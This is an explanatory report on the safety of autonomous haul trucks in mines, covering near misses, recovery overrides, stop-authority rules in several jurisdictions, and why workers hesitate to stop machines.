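In this near miss, a communications trailer failed and staff misread why the trucks had stopped. The trucks were in exception mode, held back by a safety bubble around nearby vehicles that had lost communications. A safety bubble is an area that autonomous trucks must keep out of.

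Staff believed that the trucks could not resume autonomous operation, so they sent two operators to recover them manually. Staff also gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area.

The operators had reached the trucks and were about to board when somebody deactivated the last of the vehicles that had lost communications. This removed the last bubble holding the trucks in place. The trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward.

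One operator got into the cab and took control. According to the regulator's shorter summary of the incident, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reproduce, this operator applied the brake and switched the truck to manual mode. The other operator had not yet boarded and stepped out of the way as the second truck drove past.

| Who | What they believed | What the system was doing |
|---|---|---|
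| Staff directing the recovery | The trucks had lost communications and could not resume | The trucks had communications and were waiting for the bubble to go |
| Whoever deactivated the last vehicle | Presumably, that this would not affect the trucks | That vehicle's bubble was holding both trucks |
| The two operators | Presumably, that the trucks would stay still until someone drove them | The trucks were ready to resume their last command |

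The report does not record what the people in the last two rows were thinking, but their actions make little sense otherwise. The staff's mistake was easy to make, because the trailer had failed, the trucks had stopped, and a truck does stop when it loses communications.

Deactivating a vehicle probably seemed like part of the cleanup after the failure, but the control system then treated the vehicle as no longer needing protection. Deactivation was in effect an override, and DMIRS lists people's ability to override critical safety functions among the contributory causes. The others include poor understanding of the trucks' modes, limited backup in the network and the trucks' inability to detect a person about to board. Earlier communication problems may also have made the operators less wary.

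The horn was the last protection left, and it only just worked. A person on the ground can step aside, but someone halfway up a ladder may have to jump or climb into a moving truck. The European regulation requires a warning, with time for people to get clear, if the operator cannot check that the danger zone is empty and the control system does not prevent starting while someone is there. But for mobile machinery this requirement applies only to reversing, and these trucks moved forward.

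The simplest way to prevent the near miss would have been to put both trucks into suspended mode before anyone approached them or deactivated anything. Each step the staff took might have been harmless in a different order. DMIRS called on mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. It also suggested that mines consider moving stranded trucks by tele-remote control or a "follow me" mode, so that nobody has to board them.

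### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that every system in Report 286 worked as designed. This makes such an incident hard to foresee with a traditional risk assessment, in which assessors consider how each part of the equipment might fail. They would list the trailer's failure, with "trucks stop" as its apparently safe result.

An alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the commands that people and software give. Analysts consider how each command could be dangerous, such as when it comes in the wrong order or lasts too long. Examining "deactivate vehicle" this way leads fairly directly to the danger of a truck resuming while people are beside it.

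In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues compared STPA with three other methods in workshops on haul trucks, longwalls and processing plants. Eight or nine people from the industry took part in each workshop. No method was effective on its own across all three cases. Participants rated another newer method, which examines the different ways people might decide to do a task, as the most effective overall. They had little more than an hour to learn each method and use it on a hypothetical operation, so the ratings show which methods seemed useful but are weaker evidence of which would have predicted a real accident.

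### Three other dangerous changes of state

On 11 February 2019, another truck, at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron-ore mine in Western Australia, lost its connection while reversing and stopped. When the Wi-Fi returned, its laser scanner detected a parked autonomous truck behind it. It stayed still at first, but then reversed into the parked truck. AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG* reports that its back corner hit the other truck's cab, which was empty.

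Burton (2019) reported in *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident* that, according to Fortescue's chief executive, the collision did not result from any failure of the autonomous system. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues conclude that some kind of failure must have occurred, involving communications between the truck and the control room. Neither account establishes why the truck moved after it had detected the obstacle. Either a mistaken clearance from the control room or a software fault would fit the sequence.

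Fortescue said that nobody had been at risk, which was true because both trucks were empty, but an occupied light vehicle could have been parked in the same place. The European regulation treats the return of a connection as a hazard in itself and forbids a machine from starting unexpectedly because of it. Keeping every truck suspended after a network failure would be the safest response, but at 30 seconds per truck, a controller would need more than 12 minutes to release 25 of them. A mine could instead require a check only for trucks that were reversing or have something close by.

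In the October 2018 recovery collision, a worker began manually driving a stopped autonomous truck before it had started broadcasting its position. The mine had created a single lane for other trucks to pass the stopped one. The worker drove up the ramp into that lane and could not see another autonomous truck coming from behind.

The driver in this case had full control of the truck but lacked the information to move it safely. A warning light in the cab would have helped if the driver had noticed and understood it. A more reliable safeguard would keep the parking brake on until the truck is broadcasting its position, with an override for emergencies such as a fire.

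In June 2014, a "check driver" who was in the cab of a moving autonomous truck to calibrate it accidentally switched it to manual mode and did not realise that they were now driving. The truck mounted a windrow 15 seconds later. At 20 km/h, it would have travelled 83 metres in that time. Nobody was hurt, and the mine suspended its autonomous fleet.

The operators in Report 286 thought the trucks were out of action when the software could still drive them, and the check driver thought the software was driving after it had handed over the controls. A better display could help in both cases, but a switch that is hard to move by accident would have dealt with the 2014 case more directly. The European regulation requires a mode selector that people can lock in each position, or another method that restricts certain functions to certain operators.

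Remote controls can cause the same confusion. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a drill rig that operators run with a wireless game controller. The same button does different things in drilling, setting-up and driving modes. They suggest using sound to identify the mode, so that operators don't have to look away from the work.

### Why recovery needs overrides

A safety function that stops a machine can also leave it stuck where it stopped. At Wilpinjong, the excavator's proximity stop halts any dozer that crosses a boundary 20 metres from the excavator's centre, and the dozer can then no longer be driven remotely. If the excavator cannot move away, somebody has to override the stop or walk up to the dozer and drive it out by hand.

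The mine's system therefore includes a 30-second override, which the NSW Resources Regulator says is for recovering a dozer that has touched the boundary. When the time runs out, the protection returns even if the operator has forgotten about the override.

Thirty seconds is still long enough for a collision. The dozer that hit the excavator in 2019 was reversing at 7 km/h. At that speed, a dozer travels 58 metres in thirty seconds. It could reach the centre of the excavator in about ten seconds, and its nearest edge sooner.

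Limiting the dozer's speed during the override would protect people better than shortening the override. At 1 km/h, the dozer could travel only about eight metres in 30 seconds, which may be enough to get it out of the circle. Allowing it to move only away from the excavator would be better still, as long as that direction was clear. The regulator does not say in its description whether the system has either restriction, or whether an operator can use the override several times in a row.

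The European regulation sets stricter conditions for running a machine with a protective device disabled. The hazardous functions must work only while the operator holds a control, the machine must run in conditions of reduced risk, and all other operating modes must be off. If a design cannot meet these conditions, it needs other measures that keep the area safe.

Controllers of haul trucks need overrides for a more ordinary reason, to unload trucks that get stuck. If a truck's tipping assignment fails at a dumping point, the truck stands there fully loaded and blocks those behind it. At the mine that Pascoe and colleagues studied, the control room tipped such loads remotely.

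Dumping points there had lights, and trucks were not supposed to tip on red, but human drivers sometimes did. Automation did not end the problem, because the controller, who also had 24 other trucks to think about, had to check the light before overriding the truck and could forget or misread it.

A control system that can read the light could prevent tipping when the light is red. But if the assignment failed because the system had lost contact with the light, this safeguard would block the override when the controller needed it. The system could then prompt the controller to check the light on camera, or prompt someone at the dump to confirm its colour.

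### Would the safeguards have worked?

A time limit is useful when someone might forget to restore a protection. It would have done little in Report 286, because the trucks set off as soon as the last bubble disappeared. A delay before they could move might have helped more. Sounding the horn for ten seconds first, for example, would give a person on the ladder time to climb down and the controller time to cancel the restart. It would also lengthen every routine pause, unless the system used the long warning only after a halt of several minutes.

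The value of a confirmation message depends on its content and how often it appears. If "Are you sure?" appears before every override, operators soon click through it without reading, just as operators at Northparkes learned to dismiss fault messages. In Report 286, the staff would have realised they had misunderstood the situation if they had seen a message that two trucks would resume if the vehicle was deactivated. The control system evidently had this information, since it released the trucks. Such a message would appear only when an action was about to set something moving, so people would be less likely to stop reading it.

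The trucks in Report 286 already had mode lights, and the operators did not observe them. Training might persuade more people to look, but a light shows only the truck's present mode, which can change when a worker is already on the ladder. The light is most useful as a check before approaching, followed by an action that keeps the truck in that state, such as locking an isolator at ground level.

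A mine can use its logs to see how often people bypass its protections. If controllers override the same dumping point 50 times a month, the mine should probably repair whatever keeps making the assignments fail. Incident reports will not show this pattern, because under the Department of Mines and Petroleum's code a mine reports a truck that starts when the "all clear" is not in place, but not one that fails to start on command. The failures that lead people to use an override may therefore appear only in the mine's own records. The European regulation would help investigators by requiring systems to record interventions, and to keep data on the safety decisions of some autonomous machines for a year.

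The most direct way to protect a person near the truck is to have the reset done by someone who can see the area. The Western Australian code lists remote restarting without adequate situational awareness as a risk. The European regulation goes further and allows a supervisor to start an autonomous machine remotely only when the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working.

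The word "indirectly" allows cameras, which makes the rule workable for a control room 1,500 km away but also weakens it, because a camera on the front of a truck may not show a person on the ladder or behind a wheel. The truck also blocks the view of someone standing beside it, so that person may have to walk all the way round, or have a colleague watch the far side, before anyone gives the all clear.

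Portable stop devices offer a way to protect people without having to see them all. If the two operators in Report 286 had carried devices like Caterpillar's and pressed them before approaching, the trucks would have stayed put until both operators had cleared their devices, whatever happened to the bubble. Neither the controller nor the person switching off the vehicle would have needed to know where the operators were. The devices would also stop every other autonomous truck within range, so a mine that expects frequent recoveries would want a version that can stop a single truck.

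## Who may stop the machine, and what holds them back

A portable stop device protects nobody if the person carrying it isn't allowed to press it, or is allowed to but doesn't. Most laws and codes concentrate on the equipment, requiring that a machine can stop, and many let the company decide who may stop it.

### Mining codes in Australia

Western Australia's main guidance on autonomous machines is still the code of practice that the Department of Mines and Petroleum issued in 2015. It recommends emergency procedures for isolating all or part of the autonomous area and for shutting down the machines, but it does not specify who may order or end a shutdown. It also excludes remote operations centres, where controllers may be able to stop more trucks than anyone in the pit.

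The state has since replaced the 1994 Act under which it issued the code but has kept the code. A government directory entry, ABLIS's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, still recommends it to companies as a way to meet their duties under current law. The newer code on mine traffic, the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), has a short part on autonomous machines that refers readers to the 2015 code for details. A court may use an approved code as evidence of what a company could reasonably have done, although neither code is a statute.

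The 2026 code is more specific about some ordinary stops. Supervisors must assess worsening weather and decide whether to suspend vehicle movements. In restricted areas where vehicles of different sizes work together, all mobile machines must stop before a pedestrian or service vehicle enters. This last stop takes no courage, because it happens before anyone is in danger and nobody has to judge whether the danger is real.

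The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety recommends that people acknowledge every radio message before they act on it. This prevents misunderstandings, but it could delay an emergency stop. If the acknowledgement takes two seconds, a truck at 40 km/h travels another 22 metres. When someone calls for a stop, the controller should press the button before replying.

In New South Wales, the 2020 guideline from the NSW Resources Regulator asks mines to consider autonomous stop systems in their risk assessments, but leaves open who may use them. A later fact sheet, the NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025), lists five critical controls against collisions involving autonomous machines:

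- the design of roads and other vehicle areas
- separation of people from machines
- proximity detection and collision avoidance
- autonomous systems that are fit for purpose
- effective isolation, including a check that it has worked

The regulator's assessment programme focuses on these five controls. Stop authority is not one of them, although a stop system could count as part of a fit-for-purpose autonomous system. Inspectors can easily test whether a stop button works, but it is much harder for them to find out whether a new contractor would press it.

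Both states require mines to report a machine that fails to stop. If a worker sees a danger but does not command the machine to stop, the mine has no failure to report unless the danger leads to an incident.

### The right to refuse work

Australian workers also have a general right to stop work. Under the work health and safety Acts of both states, a worker may refuse or stop work if they reasonably fear a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard. A trained health and safety representative can direct the workers they represent to do the same. The Acts also forbid employers to punish people for using these rights.

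The right to refuse unsafe work covers only the worker's own work. A truck driver who refuses to drive on a slippery ramp stops the truck, but a grader driver who refuses to work near a driverless truck stops only the grader. Automating the trucks therefore removes from the pit the drivers who could have stopped them by refusing to work. Unless the mine gives the remaining workers a stop device, they have to persuade a controller to stop a truck.

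Since 2013, US federal regulations have required offshore oil operators to give everyone on a platform the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must comply immediately. Work may resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the platform decides that the danger is over.

### Supervisors in European and German law

The European Union's machinery regulation still applies from 20 January 2027 despite this year's other changes, according to Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*. The regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function where relevant. A supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely, which HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communications equipment, describes as part of safe remote stopping. The supervisor can order the machine to stop, start, or move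 to a safe position. The machine must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

The regulation guarantees that one person can stop the machine from a distance. It governs how manufacturers design machines, so it does not settle which of a mine's employees may do so. Read literally, it also lets a supervisor stop a machine remotely only if they can see the area, the same condition it sets for starting one. Yet a supervisor whose camera has just failed has more reason to stop the machine. Manufacturers would be wise to apply the condition only to starting and moving, and to keep the stop available at all times.

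Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk AI system can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. However, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 14 is not among them. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the machinery regulation that reflect Article 14 and related articles. These are to apply by 2 August 2028, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

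The change spares manufacturers a second set of technical obligations, according to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises it because AI increasingly performs safety functions in machines and can kill people when it fails. For stopping, the gap before 2028 is small, since the machinery regulation already requires a remote stop. The delay matters more for other parts of Article 14, such as the requirement that systems help the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits and avoid relying on them too much.

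Germany's road traffic law gives the job of stopping a driverless vehicle to a technical supervisor. Nick and Deml (2025), in *The Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles*, list four tasks for the supervisor. This person contacts the passengers after the vehicle has brought itself to a safe halt, switches off the automated driving function, responds to signals about the vehicle's condition with any necessary safety measures, and approves alternative manoeuvres.

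The supervisor has a right to switch off, and a duty to do so without delay when the vehicle signals that it is necessary. The signal removes much of the supervisor's doubt, because they don't have to justify a stop that the vehicle has signalled for. But the duty depends on that signal, so if the vehicle does not detect a danger, the supervisor has to notice it and decide to act without being prompted.

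| Rule | Who may order a stop | Means | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australian code (2015) | Left to the mine | Procedure to shut the machines down | Left to the mine |
| New South Wales guideline (2020) | Left to the mine | Stop systems, if the risk assessment supports them | Left to the mine |
| Australian work health and safety Acts | Any worker, for their own work | Refusing or ceasing work | No set person |
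| US offshore rules | Everyone on the platform | An order that others must obey | The person with ultimate authority |
| EU machinery regulation | The supervisor | Remote command | The supervisor, with a view of the area |
| German road traffic law | The technical supervisor | Switching off automated driving | The technical supervisor, by approving a manoeuvre |

The European and German rules suit a vehicle with an attentive supervisor. They help less in a mine pit, where the first person to see the danger may be a water cart driver rather than the supervisor. The offshore rule fits the pit better, but it assumes that people can stop the work by telling one another to stop, which does not work when a truck has no driver.

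### Why people with the right to stop don't use it

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) studied what helps and hinders a workforce in stopping work for safety. Their title, *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, describes production pressure. Nobody forbids the stop, but the work is still waiting afterwards. Mine controllers feel this directly, because every stop adds to the telephone calls they answer about production and to the events they have to explain in a written shift report.

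Qualitative research of this kind can identify reasons for carrying on but cannot show how often each one prevents a stop. Aviation has better figures. A pilot who is unhappy with a landing approach can break it off and try again, which is called a go-around. Airlines generally require one if the aircraft is not at the right speed, height and position by a certain point. Yet crews land after about 97% of these unstable approaches, as Blajev and Curtis (2017) report in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a study for the Flight Safety Foundation.

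Nearly all those landings end safely, so crews learn that carrying on works. A light-vehicle driver who has watched a hundred trucks brake in time learns the same thing. Pilots also have a rule with measurable limits, whereas a worker in a pit usually has only an impression that something is wrong. If trained crews seldom obey a clear rule to stop, telling miners on a poster that anyone can stop the job will probably achieve little.

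People can defer to rank even when they know the rule. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (Hofling and colleagues, 1966), an unknown doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Twenty-one set out to give it before an observer intervened. When the researchers described the situation to other nurses, nearly all said they would refuse. Miners' answers to a safety survey about whether they would stop a dangerous truck may be just as misleading.

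But obedience is not inevitable. Rank and Jacobson (*Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, 1977) repeated the experiment with a drug that nurses knew well and let them talk to colleagues, as they normally would. Only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. The researchers changed both conditions at once, so the result does not show which mattered more. In a mine, workers who understand what a truck should be doing can recognise when it is doing something else, and a colleague's opinion can help them decide what to do about a vague worry if there is time to ask.

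People also fear the consequences of speaking up. Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 crew members of a European airline for *Silence That May Kill*. The crew members reported speaking up in only about half the situations where they had thought it necessary. Their reasons for silence included fear of punishment, fear of damaging relationships and a feeling that speaking up would change nothing. These answers rely on memory, and some crew members may have forgotten times when they stayed silent, so the true share could be lower.

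When everyone has the right to stop the machine, each person may leave it to someone else. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, let students overhear what sounded like a seizure over an intercom. Before it ended, 85% of those who believed they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. Later research found a weaker effect when the danger was obvious. Several people would probably act at once if a truck were sliding towards someone, but they might not if it were only going a little too fast.

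None of these experiments involved autonomous machines, which probably make workers hesitate more. A worker can radio a human driver to ask what they are doing and hear that everything is fine. A driverless truck has nobody in the cab to answer, so the worker has to stop it, ask the controller or let it continue.

Stopping a machine also removes the evidence that the stop was needed. If a worker halts a truck 40 metres from a light vehicle, nobody can be sure whether the truck would have braked by itself. In the production report, a necessary stop can look the same as a needless one.

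### How sure a person needs to be

Signal-detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, gives a rule for deciding on uncertain evidence. A person can mistakenly stop a safe machine or fail to stop a dangerous one. How much evidence they should wait for depends on how common real danger is and how serious each mistake would be.

Let p be the proportion of doubtful situations that are really dangerous. The likelihood ratio is the strength of the evidence. If a worker would see a truck take a bend this way five times as often in dangerous situations as in safe ones, the ratio is 5. A ratio below 1 means that the evidence points towards safety. If correct choices bring neither a reward nor a penalty, the average cost is lowest when the person stops whenever:

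likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a needless stop ÷ cost of a missed one)

The rule comes from comparing the expected loss from stopping with the expected loss from continuing. Before the worker looks, the odds of danger are p to 1 − p. The evidence multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio. Stopping has the lower expected loss when the new odds, multiplied by the loss from a missed stop, exceed the loss from a needless one.

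Suppose one doubtful situation in 100 is dangerous, and a missed stop is 1,000 times as bad as a needless one. The threshold is then 99 × 1/1,000, or about 0.1, so the worker should stop the truck even if what they see is up to ten times more typical of a safe truck than of a dangerous one. This is equivalent to stopping whenever the chance of danger is at least about 0.1%.

If a missed stop is only ten times as bad as a needless one, the threshold is 99 × 1/10, or 9.9. The worker should then wait for evidence that is about ten times as likely when there is danger as when there is none, which puts the chance of danger at about 9%.

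The first cost ratio is more realistic for stopping a single truck near people. If a needless stop idles a truck for three and a half minutes, 1,000 such stops lose 58 hours of truck time, or about two and a half days. A death is far worse than that. But most missed dangers do not kill anyone, because the truck brakes or the driver gets out of the way, so a missed stop does less harm on average than a death.

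### How blame raises the threshold

The rule minimises the total loss, but the worker feels their own share of it. Suppose a needless stop loses the mine one unit and a missed stop loses it 1,000. After a needless stop, a supervisor demands an explanation, colleagues complain about the lost production, and the worker worries about their contract. If this makes a needless stop feel 100 times as bad, the ratio of the two losses changes from 1 to 1,000 to 1 to 10 for the worker. The threshold rises from 0.1 to 9.9, so the worker waits for evidence 100 times as strong.

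If the mine also blames people for correct stops, because nobody can prove the stops were necessary, the threshold rises further. The worker then loses 100 units by stopping a dangerous truck and 1,000 by not stopping it, so stopping reduces the loss by only 900. The threshold becomes 99 × 100/900, or 11.

The next table shows the outcomes of 10,000 doubtful situations, 100 of them dangerous. It assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve in both safe and dangerous situations, with the average two standard deviations higher in the dangerous ones. The last row assumes clearer evidence, with the averages three standard deviations apart.

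| Threshold | Dangers missed, out of 100 | Needless stops, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no blame) | about 2 | about 5,600 |
| 9.9 (blame for lost production) | about 56 | about 160 |
| 0.1, with clearer evidence | about 1 | about 2,300 |

Blame raises the number of missed dangers from about two to 56. It also reduces needless stops by 97%, which looks like a success in a production report. If each missed danger counts as a loss of 1,000 units and each needless stop as a loss of one, the total loss rises from about 7,100 units to 56,000.

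Trust changes the threshold too. A worker who believes that a truck will brake by itself nine times out of ten will count a missed stop as a tenth as harmful, which raises the threshold from 0.1 to 1. That is sensible if the truck is that reliable. If it is less reliable than the worker believes, perhaps because the road is wet, they will wait too long even though nobody has pressured them.

People beside a haul road do not calculate likelihood ratios, and nobody has measured these costs in a mine. The table is useful mainly because it shows that a careful, well-trained worker can miss most of the dangers by responding to the incentives around them, so telling that worker to be more vigilant would change little.

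### A button that stops the whole fleet

The number of trucks stopped matters as much as the blame. Suppose it takes three minutes to check that an area is safe, and the controller then needs 30 seconds to release each truck. If only one truck is stopped, it loses three and a half minutes. If the button stops 25 trucks, the last one waits more than 15 minutes, and the fleet loses almost four truck-hours in total. That is about 68 times the time lost by stopping one truck, because the controller releases the trucks one after another.

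If a missed stop is still 1,000 times as bad as needlessly stopping one truck, the fleet-wide button raises the probability of danger at which a stop is justified from 0.1 to 6.7 percent. A worker who is unsure whether there is danger would be right to press a button that stops one truck but hesitate over one that stops them all. The design then causes the hesitation, and training cannot remove it.

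Limiting the range of a stop reduces the lost truck time, and so does releasing the trucks faster. If the controller could safely release all 25 trucks with one command after the three-minute check, the fleet would lose about an hour and a half of truck time instead of four. But a single command also makes it easy to restart a truck with someone beside it. Mines could allow the single command only for trucks far from the person who ordered the stop, and check the nearer ones individually.

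### Making stops easier without making them meaningless

Legal protection from punishment is necessary but may not be enough. The Australian right to cease work requires a reasonable concern about a serious and imminent risk. Under the first set of costs, a worker should stop a truck when the chance of danger is only 0.1%, but a concern that slight probably would not meet the legal test. A mine that wants workers to stop early therefore has to give them more protection than the law requires. Wilpinjong does this by letting any worker use the stop device for any reason, which leaves a supervisor no grounds to dispute the decision afterwards.

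Managers also have to keep the promise after the first expensive mistake. They can help by charging the production lost in a stop to the mine as a whole, rather than counting it against the crew's or controller's targets. The controller's report could record the time and place of the stop automatically, without requiring a justification. A short review might still cover what the worker saw, which can reveal a badly placed sign or a truck that turns too fast.

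A mine should expect most stops to turn out needless. At the lower threshold in the table, 98 stops in 10,000 situations are necessary and about 5,600 are not, so fewer than 2% of stops are necessary. When blame raises the threshold, the figure is about 22%. If most of a mine's stops are necessary, its workers may be waiting too long to stop the machine, and a complete absence of needless stops would be an even worse sign.

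At Toyota's plant in Kentucky, a worker pulled the cord above the assembly line almost a dozen times per shift, and typically only one of those pulls stopped the line (Mishina, 1992, *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.*). The cord first calls a team leader, and the line keeps moving if the leader can solve the problem before the car reaches the end of its section of the line. Workers can therefore raise small doubts, usually without stopping production.

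On an assembly line, a car moves slowly enough for someone to come and look before the line stops. A haul truck in a mine moves too fast for that, so it should slow down or stop first, and the controller should ask why afterwards. For a doubt that is not urgent, such as a road that seems slippery, a second button could halve the speed of nearby trucks. This would disrupt work less than a stop and would greatly shorten the braking distance. In the title *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) raise a related point, that people can often make work safer without halting everything.

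Clearer evidence is the only remedy in the table that reduces both needless stops and missed dangers. Moving from two to three standard deviations cuts needless stops by more than half and missed dangers slightly. A light on the truck that shows whether it has detected a nearby vehicle could have this effect, because workers would no longer have to guess. But the light would help only with detection, and a truck that has detected a vehicle may still slide into it.

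Practice could make people quicker to stop a machine. The Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends emergency drills that involve everyone on site and show how people respond. A mine could use such a drill to test whether people use their authority to stop a machine, by having a truck behave oddly on an empty road and recording who stops it and how long they take. This would be better evidence than a questionnaire because people may not act as they say they would, as Hofling's experiment with nurses showed. The drill should include contractors and new workers, who have the most to lose by annoying a supervisor.

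Needless stops can cause harm. Hard braking on a wet ramp can make a truck slide, and a halted robotaxi can block an ambulance. Breaking off a landing (a go-around) also carries risks. Blajev and Curtis found that about one in ten go-around reports described a potentially hazardous outcome. The threshold for stopping should be higher where stopping is dangerous.

But bad conditions often make danger more common too. If rain makes a dangerous situation three times as likely and also triples the loss from a needless stop, the two changes almost cancel out and the threshold stays at about 0.1. Rain alone is therefore a weak reason to hesitate, though it is a stronger reason to slow all the trucks before anyone has to decide.

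Frequent needless stops can also wear down the people who respond to them. A controller who handles 57 needless stops for every necessary one may begin to release trucks without checking. Some systems guard against this by letting only the person who ordered a stop clear it, as Caterpillar's portable device does. This also prevents an impatient manager from overruling the worker remotely.
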